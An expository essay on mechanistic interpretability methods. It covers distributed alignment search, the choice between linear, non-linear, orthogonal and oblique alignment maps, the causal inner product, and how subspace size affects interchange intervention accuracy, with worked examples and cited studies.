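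Sutter and colleagues trained networks on the three-pair task without steering them towards a particular algorithm. Linear maps gave a higher IIA to the algorithm that computes E₂ and (E₁ or E₃) than to its rival, (E₁ and E₂) or (E₂ and E₃). Yet a non-linear map with a single reversible layer and a hidden size of 4 matched the rival almost perfectly, while in the network's second layer no hidden size gave the first algorithm a perfect match. Both kinds of map are small here, since a full orthogonal map of 24 neurons has only 276 free parameters. A researcher who allows only linear maps would therefore favour a different algorithm from one who also allows small non-linear maps. Sutter and colleagues hypothesise that the networks may encode the rival's variables linearly at first and non-linearly later.

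A more basic objection is that the length of a description depends on the language. In a language that numbers the neurons, naming one of 4,096 takes 12 bits, while a general direction takes 65,520. After a rotation of the residual stream, which leaves the network's function unchanged, the variable that took 12 bits takes 65,520. Another language might treat polar coordinates as a basic operation. The lengths in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most the size of a program that translates between them, but this is little help here because that size can exceed the difference between the two maps' description lengths.

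The choice of description language is less arbitrary if descriptions can refer to the network's own weights. If the next layer has 16,384 neurons, naming the direction that one of them reads takes only 14 bits. Rotating the residual stream does not change this, because the weights rotate too. Such a language favours maps built from whatever the network reads, and these maps can be nonlinear. For example, a map that uses eight neurons to recover the length of a vector in a plane needs 112 bits to name the neurons, plus a short formula.

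### How much computation a map can do

A linear map can compute far less than an unrestricted map, which can implement the whole algorithm as a lookup table. However, a linear map can still perform addition.

Suppose one layer stores the numbers x and y on separate neurons, a later layer adds them, and a researcher proposes that the first layer already contains the sum. The orthogonal map with coordinates (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2 passes every test of this proposal. With base (2, 3) and source (6, 1), swapping the first coordinate inserts the source's sum of 7 and keeps the base's difference of −1, which gives (3, 4). The later layer adds these to get 7, as predicted. The network still does the addition in the later layer, although the map makes the sum appear to be ready earlier.

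Polar coordinates involve a square root and an angle, so their formulas are more complicated than a sum. But they have no parameters to fit, so a researcher cannot tailor them to whichever algorithm they propose. The danger depends on how far fitting can tailor a map to the algorithm, which can be measured. John Hewitt and Percy Liang did this for probes by training them on arbitrary labels as well as real ones. If a class of probes learns the arbitrary labels equally well, it can memorise them. Sutter and colleagues point out that Aryaman Arora and colleagues have already applied this method to causal abstraction. They add that the debate over how to balance a probe's complexity against its accuracy was never settled.

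### Prediction on new inputs

The strongest form of the simplicity argument is that simple maps generalise better. Learning theory supports it up to a point. Fix in advance a code for maps that uses L bits, and draw n independent training pairs. With 95% probability, every map in the code satisfies

IIA on new pairs ≥ IIA on the training pairs − √((L ln 2 + ln 20)/(2n)).

A single direction takes 65,520 bits to describe, so with a million pairs the loss is at most 15 percentage points. For the full orthogonal map, the bound is over 100 points, which is no guarantee at all. The guarantee is therefore better for maps with shorter descriptions.

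Testing the map on held-out pairs gives a much better bound. The map is already fixed by then, so L is 0, and with 10,000 held-out pairs the margin is about 1.2 points whether or not the map is linear. For pairs drawn in the same way as the training pairs, testing therefore makes it almost unnecessary to appeal to simplicity. Neither calculation covers new kinds of input.

In their main experiment on indirect objects, Sutter and colleagues used different sentences for training and testing, but the same names appeared in both sets. They then repeated the experiment on the same 410-million-parameter Pythia model with completely different names in each set. On the untrained model, they could no longer find an alignment, even with a complex non-linear map. The perfect scores on untrained models may therefore have depended on learning how the hidden state represented particular names.

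On the fully trained model, however, the non-linear map still matched the algorithm perfectly on the new names, while the linear map's IIA was reasonably high. The paper's main text mentions only that the non-linear map failed to generalise, so a reader could think that non-linear maps fail this test in general. The test distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that had not, but it gave no advantage to linear maps.

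### Predicting when a model will be right

A more ambitious test is whether a located variable helps predict the model's behaviour. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) altered each of five tasks in two ways that should not matter, and tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly after each change.

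They first ran DAS on ordinary examples that the model answered correctly. When the task was to name a city's country, for instance, DAS located a block for the country. To judge the model's answer to a new prompt, they copied that block's value from the new prompt into several of the ordinary examples. If the model then gave the same country as it had for the new prompt, they took this as a sign that its answer had been right, because a model using its usual procedure should have stored a usable value in that block.

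They compared this method with the model's confidence in its answer and with a linear probe trained to recognise correct answers from the hidden state at the prompt's last token. The score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. The table shows results for one alteration per task and for the best of four confidence measures.

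| Task and alteration | Confidence | Last-token probe | Swapping the located variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? New currency symbol | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Indirect object, with Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Country of a city, after two examples from Suriname | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice, with a misleading extra option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Refusing Harry Potter questions, reworded | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

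Swapping performed best in eight of the ten altered settings and raised the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. The advantage in the last row is smaller than the variation between repeated samples. The multiple-choice result is also modest, probably because the questions cover many subjects and the proposed algorithm describes only how the model selects an option.

These results are good evidence that linear maps can find variables that matter beyond the examples used to fit them. They are weaker evidence for requiring linearity, because Huang and colleagues tested no non-linear map and note that their method would work with one. The last-token probe was also linear, but its score fell from 0.955 on ordinary price questions to 0.63 when the currency symbol changed. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference in generalisation to whether the model uses the feature to produce its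 answer.

The experiment also shows that a parameter count is a poor predictor of generalisation. For the indirect-object task, the researchers fitted a 256-dimensional block, which has 983,040 free parameters, on 10,000 pairs. The learning-theory formula gives no guarantee for such a map, but its predictions carried over almost perfectly to Chinese names.

### Maps built from the network's own parts

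Geiger and colleagues offer an explanation for why some maps carry over to new inputs and others do not. An algorithm predicts behaviour on new inputs only if the network fits them to the same template, so that each variable takes the right value where the rest of the procedure uses it. There is little reason to expect this when a map picks out internal states that are foreign to how the system works, and states native to the system are a better guide to its behaviour on new inputs.

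They cite Huang and colleagues in support, and suggest that this view may partly motivate the focus on linear maps. They also connect it with simplicity. People tend to propose short, general algorithms, and there is evidence that both humans and neural networks learn in ways that resemble compression. A short algorithm may therefore resemble what a successful learner found. This is a reason to prefer simple algorithms, but it doesn't directly support preferring simple maps.

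Geiger and colleagues don't define "native" precisely. A natural reading is that a state is native if the network's components write and read it. Many linear subspaces qualify, since every component begins with a matrix product. But a direction that no later component uses would not, and some nonlinear quantities would, such as a vector's length within a plane when an MLP recovers it. On this reading, linearity is a reasonable first guess about what is native to a transformer, but evidence about a particular network can override it.

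### Whether linearity is only a proxy

If the aim is prediction on new inputs, one could drop the linear restriction and test how well each map predicts on them. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a public competition in which entrants to the variable-locating task submitted a trained map, its inverse and the positions of the relevant coordinates. The organisers could score any class of map this way, and both methods entered were non-linear extensions of DAS.

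Trying many classes of map makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, as a defender of linear maps might point out, but the effect is small. Testing 1,000 maps on the same 10,000 held-out pairs widens the margin of error from 1.2 to 2.2 points, and checking the final choice on a fresh test set removes the problem.

A better answer is that researchers can test only the changes they think of. Different names, currencies and wordings are easy to try, but an explanation should also hold for changes that nobody has listed. Restricting the map in advance, based on how transformers work, gives some protection against failures on those unlisted changes. Held-out accuracy on familiar kinds of input is not enough. *Parasite Features* (Sutter et al.) found that linear maps only slightly freer than rotations can fit spurious variables and still do well on held-out tests. Because those maps are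 linear, the result counts equally against treating linearity as sufficient protection.

Simplicity therefore justifies trying a small linear block first, and keeping it if a non-linear map does no better on altered inputs. It gives little reason to reject a small non-linear map that does better on those inputs and fails, as it should, on an untrained copy of the network. To choose between maps with similar IIA, Huang and colleagues suggest preferring the one that better predicts when the model will be right. In their data, these predictions improved as IIA rose, but stopped improving once IIA approached 1. Some blocks in early layers had a high IIA but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes those variables easily whether or not its final answer is right.

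## Choosing between orthogonal and oblique maps

A researcher who chooses a linear map must still decide whether its blocks have to be perpendicular. DAS requires this, and recent studies such as *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) still use DAS with that requirement. The requirement suits a network that stores its variables in perpendicular directions. In other networks, an orthogonal map can mix two variables that an oblique map would separate. But oblique maps are more flexible, and Sutter and colleagues found that even slightly oblique ones can fit variables the network does not use.

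### Why features may not be perpendicular

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) defines superposition as linearly encoding more features than there are neurons. If networks use superposition, their feature directions cannot all be orthogonal.

The overlap between feature directions can be small. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, which puts them within about a degree of perpendicular. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension, so a network could store far more features than it has dimensions and still keep every pair almost perpendicular.

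Some variables overlap much more than that. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) examines two timing variables that a model tracks at once, each in its own plane. The angle between the planes was 54.8 degrees, and it rose to 78.3 degrees after the researchers removed the direction in which the planes were most closely aligned. For one of the variables, a decoder that used only the removed direction kept about 47% of the above-chance accuracy achieved with the full plane. Because the two planes are not orthogonal, an orthogonal map cannot give each variable its whole plane.

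### How the two swaps differ

The orthogonal swap is

h′ = h_b + U Uᵀ (h_s − h_b),

where U, which many papers write as Q, holds the block's directions as before. For an oblique map, let A be any invertible d × d matrix, and let D be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coordinate in the block and a 0 for every other coordinate. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, write the swap as

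h′ = A⁻¹( (I − D) A h_b + D A h_s ),

where I is the identity matrix. Rearranging gives

h′ = h_b + A⁻¹ D A (h_s − h_b).

If A is orthogonal, its inverse is its transpose, and A⁻¹ D A is the same as U Uᵀ.

The difference is easiest to see when the block has one dimension. The orthogonal swap is then

h′ = h_b + u (u · (h_s − h_b)),

and the oblique swap is

h′ = h_b + a (b · (h_s − h_b)),

where the reading vector b is a row of A and the writing vector a is the matching column of A⁻¹. Both swaps measure how much the source differs from the base in one feature and then move the base by that amount. An orthogonal swap has to measure and move along the same vector u. An oblique swap requires only that b · a = 1, which ensures that reading the edited state with b gives the source's value.

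Suppose a network stores two features with the writing vectors

a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8),

which are about 53 degrees apart. The reading vectors

b₁ = (1, −0.75) and b₂ = (0, 1.25)

recover the features exactly, because b₁ · a₁ and b₂ · a₂ equal 1 while b₁ · a₂ and b₂ · a₁ equal 0. Let the base have feature values (1, 0) and the source (0, 1). Their hidden states are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Taking feature 1 from the source should give the feature values (0, 0).

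| Swap of feature 1 | Edited state | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal, along a₁ | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Orthogonal, along b₁ | (0.36, 0.48) | 0 | 0.6 |
| Oblique, reading with b₁ and writing with a₁ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The swap along a₁ changes only feature 1, but by the wrong amount, because the source's feature 2 also has a component along a₁. The swap along b₁ measures feature 1 correctly but moves the state in a direction that also changes feature 2. Swaps along a single direction u are always correct only if a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular, because u must be parallel to a₁ to change feature 1 alone and perpendicular to a₂ to keep feature 2 from affecting the measurement.

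DAS could still achieve a perfect IIA on this network. Suppose each feature is always 0 or 1, and later layers depend only on whether it exceeds 0.5. The direction halfway between a₁ and b₁, (3, −1)/√10, leaves both features at 0.25 in the swap above. The network correctly treats both as 0, and the same direction gives the right result for all 16 pairs of base and source. With two neurons and this threshold, some direction succeeds whenever the writing vectors are between 45 and 90 degrees apart, but none does when they are closer. A perfect IIA from an orthogonal map is therefore not evidence that the features are perpendicular. The error would show only in a network that uses the features' exact values, or on inputs where the features take values near the threshold.

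### Storing features linearly and reading them linearly

Garg and colleagues derive the general condition behind this example. If the state is h = z₁a₁ + … + zₘaₘ, reading feature i gives

bᵢ · h = zᵢ (bᵢ · aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ (bᵢ · aⱼ) over all other features j.

The reading is accurate if bᵢ · aᵢ is close to 1 and the remaining sum is close to 0. Each writing vector must therefore be nearly perpendicular to the other features' reading vectors, but not necessarily to their writing vectors. In the example, a₁ is perpendicular to b₂ although it is far from perpendicular to a₂.

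Such reading vectors may not exist if the state has too few dimensions. Let k again be the largest number of features active at once. The number of dimensions needed for linear reading grows roughly as k², rather than k, because interference adds up. Among m random directions in d dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is roughly √(log m / d). If all k active features shift a reading the same way, the error is roughly k times this overlap, so keeping it small requires d to be on the order of k² log m.

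Suppose a network has a million features with ten active at once, and a linear reading must tell whether each one is on or off. A standard bound for random directions guarantees success with about 22,000 dimensions. This rises to about 88,000 with twenty active features, but only to about 33,000 with ten active out of a billion. These are worst-case guarantees, and a network that tolerates occasional errors could use fewer dimensions.

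Garg and colleagues show that clever arrangements cannot do much better. They prove that with too few dimensions, any large enough group of features contains a pair that interfere. There are then so many interfering pairs that some reading vector must pick up at least 2k other features. At least k of these push the reading in the same direction, so it fails when they are all active.

This proof covers every choice of reading and writing vectors, including strongly oblique ones. The arrangement that nearly reaches the limit reads and writes each feature with the same vector, so separate reading vectors add little to the number of features a network can store. Superposition alone is therefore little reason to expect a strongly oblique code. If features are nearly perpendicular and few are active, an ordinary orthogonal swap is also approximately right. The amount it writes is wrong by at most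 the sum of the errors in reading the source and the base. The case for an oblique map therefore depends on how much the particular variables overlap.

Strongly oblique codes are still possible. Garg and colleagues construct one from nearly perpendicular vectors cᵢ, one for each feature, and two further vectors p and q that are nearly perpendicular to them and to each other:

aᵢ = cᵢ + λp and bᵢ = cᵢ + λq.

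With λ = 3, any two writing vectors are about 26 degrees apart (a cosine of about 0.9), and so are any two reading vectors. But a feature's own reading and writing vectors are about 84 degrees apart. The readings are accurate because p, which all the writing vectors share, is nearly perpendicular to every reading vector.

An orthogonal swap along a writing vector would fail badly here, because it would treat 0.9 of every difference in another feature as a difference in the feature being swapped. A swap along cᵢ would work, since it reads and writes only the part that belongs to feature i and leaves the shared part unchanged. So even when writing vectors overlap, an orthogonal map may still isolate the variable along a perpendicular direction if the state has spare directions that nothing reads.

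Garg and colleagues also show that such codes require long vectors. If no reading or writing vector is longer than γ, and the reading error is below ε, the cosine between a feature's reading and writing vectors is at least (1 − ε)/γ². If the vectors have length one and there is no error, the two vectors coincide and different features are perpendicular. Sparse autoencoders have one set of weights for detecting a feature and another for adding it back to the state, and researchers have disagreed about which set gives the feature's "true" direction. Under Garg and colleagues' account, a feature has both a reading and a writing direction, which can differ.

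An oblique map on d dimensions is invertible, so it has exactly d coordinates and cannot expose more than d features at once. For instance, suppose three features have writing vectors of length one in a plane, spaced 120 degrees apart. These vectors sum to zero, so their dot products with any vector also sum to zero. A vector that reads the first feature with weight 1 must therefore read the other two with weights that sum to −1. At least one of them interferes with a weight of −0.5 or lower, whatever angles the map allows. This limit rarely restricts the number of variables in an algorithm, which is usually small, but it means that a block may be unable to exclude all the other features in a crowded hidden state.

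### What the extra freedom costs

An orthogonal swap of k dimensions in a d-dimensional space has k(d − k) free parameters. An oblique swap has twice as many, because the researcher must choose both the subspace to write to and the differences to ignore. For k = 1 and d = 4,096, the counts are 4,095 and 8,190. The extra parameters make it possible to measure one property of the source and use it to shift the base in an unrelated direction, provided the vectors used for measuring and shifting are not perpendicular.

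Oblique swaps can also make larger edits. An orthogonal swap never moves the base further than copying the source's entire state would. In the worked example, copying the entire state would move the base by 0.89, but the oblique swap moved it by 1. The effect grows as the angle between the features shrinks. When two writing vectors of length one are separated by an angle φ in a plane, the reading vectors have length 1/sin φ, which is 1.25 at 53 degrees and 5.8 at 10 degrees. At 10 degrees, an oblique swap can therefore amplify noise along the reading vector almost six times, whereas an orthogonal swap doesn't amplify it.

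Geiger and colleagues wrote that they originally kept the matrix in DAS orthonormal to make the search focus on rotation rather than scaling. However, scaling coordinates inside a block doesn't affect a swap, and neither does any other invertible change inside the block. The important difference between orthogonal and oblique maps is that oblique maps can change angles. Geiger and colleagues also note that the starting matrix affects which solution the search finds, so an orthogonal search can miss a good alignment too.

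Orthogonal maps are cheap to invert, since the inverse is the transpose. This matters less for one small block, because a search can train the block's k directions alone, as *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for methods that isolate attributes in language models, does. An oblique search can use a similar shortcut. If the columns of W are k writing vectors and the columns of R are k reading vectors, then

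h′ = h_b + W (RᵀW)⁻¹ Rᵀ (h_s − h_b)

is an oblique swap that requires inverting only a k × k matrix. That inversion becomes unstable if the reading and writing vectors are close to perpendicular.

Grant and colleagues used a full matrix in their experiments on artificial data. They built it as

A = (M Mᵀ + 0.1 I) S,

where M is a learned square matrix and S is a learned diagonal matrix whose entries cannot be zero. The term 0.1 I keeps the first factor invertible. This form covers only some of the invertible matrices. With two dimensions, it cannot produce the 45-degree rotation that solved the first worked example, where a network stored x and y as their sum and difference. A researcher who replaces an orthogonal search with an oblique one should therefore check that the new search still includes the orthogonal maps. Otherwise a lower IIA may reflect only how the researcher constructed the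 matrix.

Grant and colleagues used this form to reach an IIA of 0.997 on states with two meaningful dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise. The result shows that gradient descent can train such a map, but not that the map needed to be oblique. The two features lay on perpendicular axes by construction, and the team reported no comparison with an orthogonal map on that task. They used an orthogonal matrix in their language model experiment.

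### Angles depend on an inner product

An inner product is a rule that defines lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product is the most familiar one. Others have the form xᵀGy, where G is a symmetric matrix that gives every non-zero vector a positive length. In the worked example, the matrix

G = AᵀA, with rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125),

makes the writing vectors perpendicular, since a₁ᵀGa₂ = 0. It also turns each writing vector into the matching reading vector: Ga₁ = b₁ and Ga₂ = b₂. Every oblique map is orthogonal under some inner product of this kind. A researcher who chooses orthogonal maps fixes the inner product in advance, and one who chooses oblique maps fits it to the data.

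Yao and colleagues explain why the choice needs justification. If a change of coordinates multiplies every hidden state by an invertible matrix M, writing vectors are also multiplied by M, but reading vectors must be multiplied by the inverse transpose of M to give the same readings. They prove that no general rule for converting one kind of vector into the other holds under all such changes. An inner product provides a rule that holds only under changes that preserve the inner product. The permitted changes in the residual stream are rotations, which preserve the dot product, but the permitted changes at keys, queries and values do not.

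Yao and colleagues use the example of a well-known study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues, who got a vector by subtracting one average hidden state from another. Adding the vector to a hidden state treats it as a writing vector. Removing the state's component along the vector also treats it as a reading vector, which assumes the dot product. In the two-feature example, removing the component along a₁ from a state with feature values (1, 1) leaves the state (0, 0.8), where feature 1 is −0.6 instead of 0. Both interventions worked, but Yao and colleagues point out that they rest on different assumptions.

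### The causal inner product

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposes a principled replacement for the dot product at a model's last layer. At that layer, the probability of token y is proportional to exp(h · γ_y), where h is the final hidden state and γ_y is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. As with queries and keys, a matching change to every h can cancel any invertible linear change to the rows, leaving the probabilities the same. The training objective depends only on these probabilities, so it does not determine the angles between the vectors.

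Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without changing the other. Language and gender are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The difference between the rows for "queen" and "king" acts as a reading vector for gender. The writing vector for gender is the direction in which h must move to change gender without changing any concept separable from it. Park and colleagues prove that this writing vector must be perpendicular to the reading vector of every such concept, which is an exact form of Garg and colleagues' condition.

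A causal inner product is one under which the reading vectors of separable concepts are perpendicular. If there are enough separable concepts, it converts each reading vector into the matching writing vector. To estimate one, Park and colleagues assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept says little about a separable one. This leaves d free parameters, and they have no principle for setting them. They choose the simplest option:

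⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ y,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows across the vocabulary. The writing vector is then Cov(γ)⁻¹ times the reading vector. This is equivalent to whitening the rows, a linear change that makes their covariance the identity, and then taking ordinary dot products. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) describes whitening hidden states in the same spirit, as a choice of how to measure angles.

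Park and colleagues tested this on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, and the larger dot products were mostly between related concepts, such as different verb forms. The ordinary dot product also worked fairly well in LLaMA-2 but failed in Gemma-2B, where the causal dot product still gave the expected pattern. They also added the writing vectors to hidden states. After the prompt "Long live the", adding the gender vector made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. Across 15 such prompts, it raised "queen" relative to "king" without changing "King" relative to "king".

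### Random vectors are nearly perpendicular too

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the near-perpendicular angles are weak evidence. It uses the code from a later paper that applied the same whitening to hierarchies of concepts in Gemma-2B. The directions for joy and sadness were perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories made of random, unrelated objects gave the same pattern, and so did an untrained unembedding matrix with random entries.

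In Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.022. Whitening also spreads the token vectors apart. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular, and any invented system of categories would then pass the test. A cosine close to zero therefore supports a claim about meaning only if it is clearly smaller than the cosines between unrelated concepts. Lee and colleagues agree that these observations weakened the original claims.

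The overlap between some related concepts is not decisive either, because shared words could explain part of the pattern among verb forms and languages. For example, the pairs "accept" and "accepts", and "accept" and "accepting", share the word "accept". Even if the three token vectors were perpendicular and equally long, the differences within the two pairs would have a cosine of 0.5, because both subtract the vector for "accept".

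*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) found that 28 contrasts between pairs of languages, in three models, were largely separable under the causal inner product. Those results need the same comparison with unrelated concepts before they count as evidence for that inner product. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) tested a method that adds whitening when it aligns concept directions, and found no benefit from it across 17 models and four language pairs.

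The critique affects neither the algebra nor the intervention results. Those results are the better evidence, because they show that a writing vector changes gender without changing capitalisation, which a near-zero cosine cannot establish. But Park and colleagues ran the interventions only with writing vectors from the causal inner product, so the results do not show how much worse the dot product would have been.

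For most alignment maps, the larger limitation is that the unembedding rows define an inner product only at the last layer. In earlier layers, one could use the covariance of the hidden states instead. In the worked example, if the two features vary independently and with equal variance, the inverse of the covariance matrix is proportional to G, and searching for an orthogonal map after whitening finds the correct oblique swap. This still works if the variances differ, but correlations between the features distort the inner product. For example, if the sampled French texts were mostly about men, whitening would build part of that correlation between language and gender into the inner product, as if it came from the network. Whitening also scales up directions in which the states hardly vary, where noise may dominate.

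### Making the choice

| Map | Free parameters for a block of k dimensions | Where it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | k(d − k) | The residual stream, if the variables overlap little | Mixes variables that overlap strongly |
| Orthogonal after whitening | k(d − k) | Data in which the features vary independently | Mistakes correlations in the data for structure in the network |
| Oblique | 2k(d − k) | Keys, queries and values, or variables that overlap strongly | Fits a variable the network does not use |

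In the residual stream, an orthogonal map is the better first choice. It has half the degrees of freedom, cannot enlarge a difference between hidden states, and tolerates moderate overlap between the variables' writing vectors when later layers respond only to whether a value crosses a threshold. An oblique map is worth trying if swapping one variable also partly changes another. Before fitting one, a researcher can estimate each writing vector as the average change in the hidden state when only that variable changes and everything else is balanced. If these vectors are close to perpendicular, an oblique map has little to correct, and a large gain in IIA is suspect.

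For a one-dimensional block, anyone who reports an oblique map should also report the angle between its reading and writing vectors. The cosine of this angle is 1/(|a| |b|), since a · b = 1. In the worked example the cosine is 0.8 and the angle is 37 degrees. An angle near zero means an orthogonal map would have done almost as well. An angle near 90 degrees means the swap reads from one part of the hidden state and writes to another, so the researcher needs separate evidence that the network itself connects the two.

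## Choosing the dimension of the subspace

A researcher using an orthogonal map still has to choose k, the number of dimensions in each variable's block. This choice greatly affects what a linear map can fit. With k = 1, a swap measures and moves the hidden state along a single line, but with k in the hundreds, a block may hold all the information needed to compute a variable that the network has not computed yet.

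### How the freedom grows with k

Specifying the block's k directions takes (d − 1) + (d − 2) + … + (d − k) numbers, counted as for a full orthogonal map. Rotating the directions within the block does not change the swap, so k(k − 1)/2 of those numbers have no effect, leaving k(d − k) free parameters. The table gives the count for a state with 4,096 dimensions.

| k | Free parameters | Average share of the squared distance from base to source that a random block copies |
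|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,095 | 0.02% |
| 8 | 32,704 | 0.2% |
| 64 | 258,048 | 1.6% |
| 256 | 983,040 | 6.3% |
| 2,048 | 4,194,304 | 50% |
| 4,095 | 4,095 | 99.98% |
| 4,096 | 0 | 100% |

The last column is k/d, which describes a block before any training. Even at this stage, a block with half the dimensions can change the output noticeably.

The count is the same for k and d − k because the two swaps are the same operation. With P as the projection onto the block,

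h′ = h_b + P(h_s − h_b) = h_s + (I − P)(h_b − h_s).

Copying k dimensions from the source into the base gives the same state as copying the other d − k dimensions from the base into the source. On the four-object task, using 15 of the 16 dimensions as a block for L is therefore equivalent to using the remaining dimension as a block for R, with the base and source swapped. A high IIA would show that R has its own direction, but little about how the layer stores L.

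A larger block can lower the best attainable IIA, which a richer class of maps cannot do, because it replaces more of the representation with values from the source, including parts that should not change. Geiger and colleagues saw such a drop when they aligned a two-variable algorithm with layer 11 of BERT. IIA was 0.91, 0.92 and 0.86 with blocks of 64, 128 and 256 dimensions per variable, though an incomplete search could also explain the drop at 256.

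### What copying the whole state achieves

At k = d, the swap replaces the base's entire hidden state with the source's. The network then produces the same output as it does on the source, and IIA equals the share of pairs for which the causal model predicts that output.

In the four-object task, suppose that L and R are independent, that each is true half the time, and that the researcher swaps L. The algorithm predicts "true" if the source's L equals the base's R. After a full copy, the network answers "true" if the source's L equals the source's R. The two answers agree exactly when base and source have the same R, which is 50% of pairs. At k = 0, the swap changes nothing, so they agree exactly when base and source have the same L, which is also 50% of pairs. IIA is therefore at chance at both ends of the range of k, and it can rise well above chance only if the swapped block separates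 L from R.

The score from copying the full representation depends on how the researcher draws the base and source pairs. If base and source share R in 80% of the pairs, a full copy scores 80%. If the predicted output is always the source's own answer, a full copy scores 100%, so isolating a variable in a smaller subspace cannot raise the score.

In a transformer, the score at k = d usually has to be measured. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that a full copy reproduces the source's output exactly if it covers every position of a layer and the inputs have equal length, or if it covers the last position after the final layer. A copy at a single position before the final layer may not, because later layers still use the base's other positions.

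*RAVEL* avoids the problem by scoring two requirements. If a block holds a city's continent, replacing its value for Paris with its value for Tokyo should make the model complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", but the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The benchmark averages the success rates on the two kinds of prompt. A block that carried every attribute of the city would score close to 1 on the first kind and close to 0 on the second, for an average of about 0.5. An empty block would get the same average, with the two scores reversed.

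### How non-linearity returns through the value map

A linear alignment map places no limit on the value map, which may assign values to the block's settings in any way. Suppose a layer holds two bits, a and b, on separate neurons, and the next layer computes their exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1. It uses only the sum s = a + b, through

ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1),

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. This gives 0, 1 and 0 for sums of 0, 1 and 2.

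Now suppose a researcher proposes that the earlier layer already contains the exclusive-or, and replaces the base's component along the single direction (1, 1)/√2 with the source's. With base (1, 1) and source (0, 1), the edited state is (0.5, 0.5). Its sum is 1, so the network outputs 1, as the algorithm predicts. All 16 pairs of base and source match the algorithm's predictions, because the edited state always has the source's sum and the network's output depends only on that sum.

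The value map needed here sends the sums 0 and 2 to one value and 1 to the other. No threshold on a line can do that, so the value map is non-linear even though the alignment map is a rotation and k is 1. The match is a valid causal abstraction because the coordinate determines and controls the exclusive-or, but the layer has not yet computed the exclusive-or. A plot of the coordinate would show this, because the four possible inputs fall at three places on the line and a finished exclusive-or would need only two.

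Larger blocks can pass the test without a convenient sum. If a block contains both a and b, swapping it copies both, and the test passes for any variable that the algorithm computes from a and b alone, however complicated the rule. On the four-object task, eight of the sixteen input numbers describe the first two objects. Copying those eight numbers into the network's input passes the test for L almost perfectly, although the network has not yet computed anything. An eight-dimensional block in the first layer could pass for the same reason.

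Geiger and colleagues checked for this by fixing the block they had found and searching inside it for a subspace with half as many dimensions that represented one of the variable's inputs. In the four-object network, they searched L's block for the identity of the first object. IIA was 0.51, close to chance, which supports their view that the layer had computed the equality.

The result was different in BERT, on the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another that differs from it by a single word. The proposed variable recorded whether the first word implies the second, as "dog" implies "mammal". Aligning this variable with a block of 256 of the 768 dimensions at layer 9 gave an IIA of 1.00, but a search inside that block for the identity of one word reached 0.98. The researchers concluded that the block was a "data structure" holding the two words rather than a representation of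 the relation between them.

The ordinary test cannot detect this difference because any invertible change inside a block preserves every abstraction built on whole blocks, as Zaghw and colleagues proved.

Replacing the coordinates (a, b) with (a ⊕ b, b), where ⊕ is exclusive-or, breaks the match between blocks and variables if a and b are in separate blocks. Zaghw and colleagues show that setting a to 0 would then mean copying the second coordinate into the first, so the intervention no longer sets a fixed value. If a and b share a block, the change is harmless, because under the theory a two-dimensional block that holds a and b is as good as one that holds a ⊕ b and b. Every dimension added to a block therefore brings more of the network's non-linear computation under the value map, where the linear restriction does not apply.

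A value map that merges settings can also hide leakage between blocks. In another example from the same paper, one block holds the bits x₁ and x₂, a second block holds x₃ and x₄, and each variable is the exclusive-or of its block. Combining x₃ with both bits of the first block, again by exclusive-or, mixes the two blocks. The first variable nevertheless stays the same, because

(x₁ ⊕ x₃) ⊕ (x₂ ⊕ x₃) = x₁ ⊕ x₂.

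### Why small datasets make one direction flexible

Even k = 1 gives a search considerable freedom when there are few inputs. Take n hidden states in d dimensions and give each a label of 1 or −1 in any way at all. A direction w and a constant c that reproduce the labels must satisfy

w · hᵢ + c = yᵢ for every state i.

These are n equations in d + 1 unknowns. A solution always exists if n is at most d + 1 and the states are in general position (none lies in the flat space spanned by the others). A hyperplane can therefore separate up to d + 1 such points under any two-way labelling. With 4,096 dimensions, it can separate 4,097 arbitrarily labelled inputs. Thomas Cover's 1965 counting theorem shows that with twice as many points, a hyperplane can still separate them under exactly half of all labellings.

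For a swap to work, w must separate the labels, and later layers must respond when the state moves along w. But if n is well below d + 1, many directions satisfy the equations for separating the labels. With 800 inputs in 2,048 dimensions, 1,249 degrees of freedom remain. Gradient descent can use them to tilt w towards a direction that affects the output, and so fit the training pairs without generalizing to other inputs.

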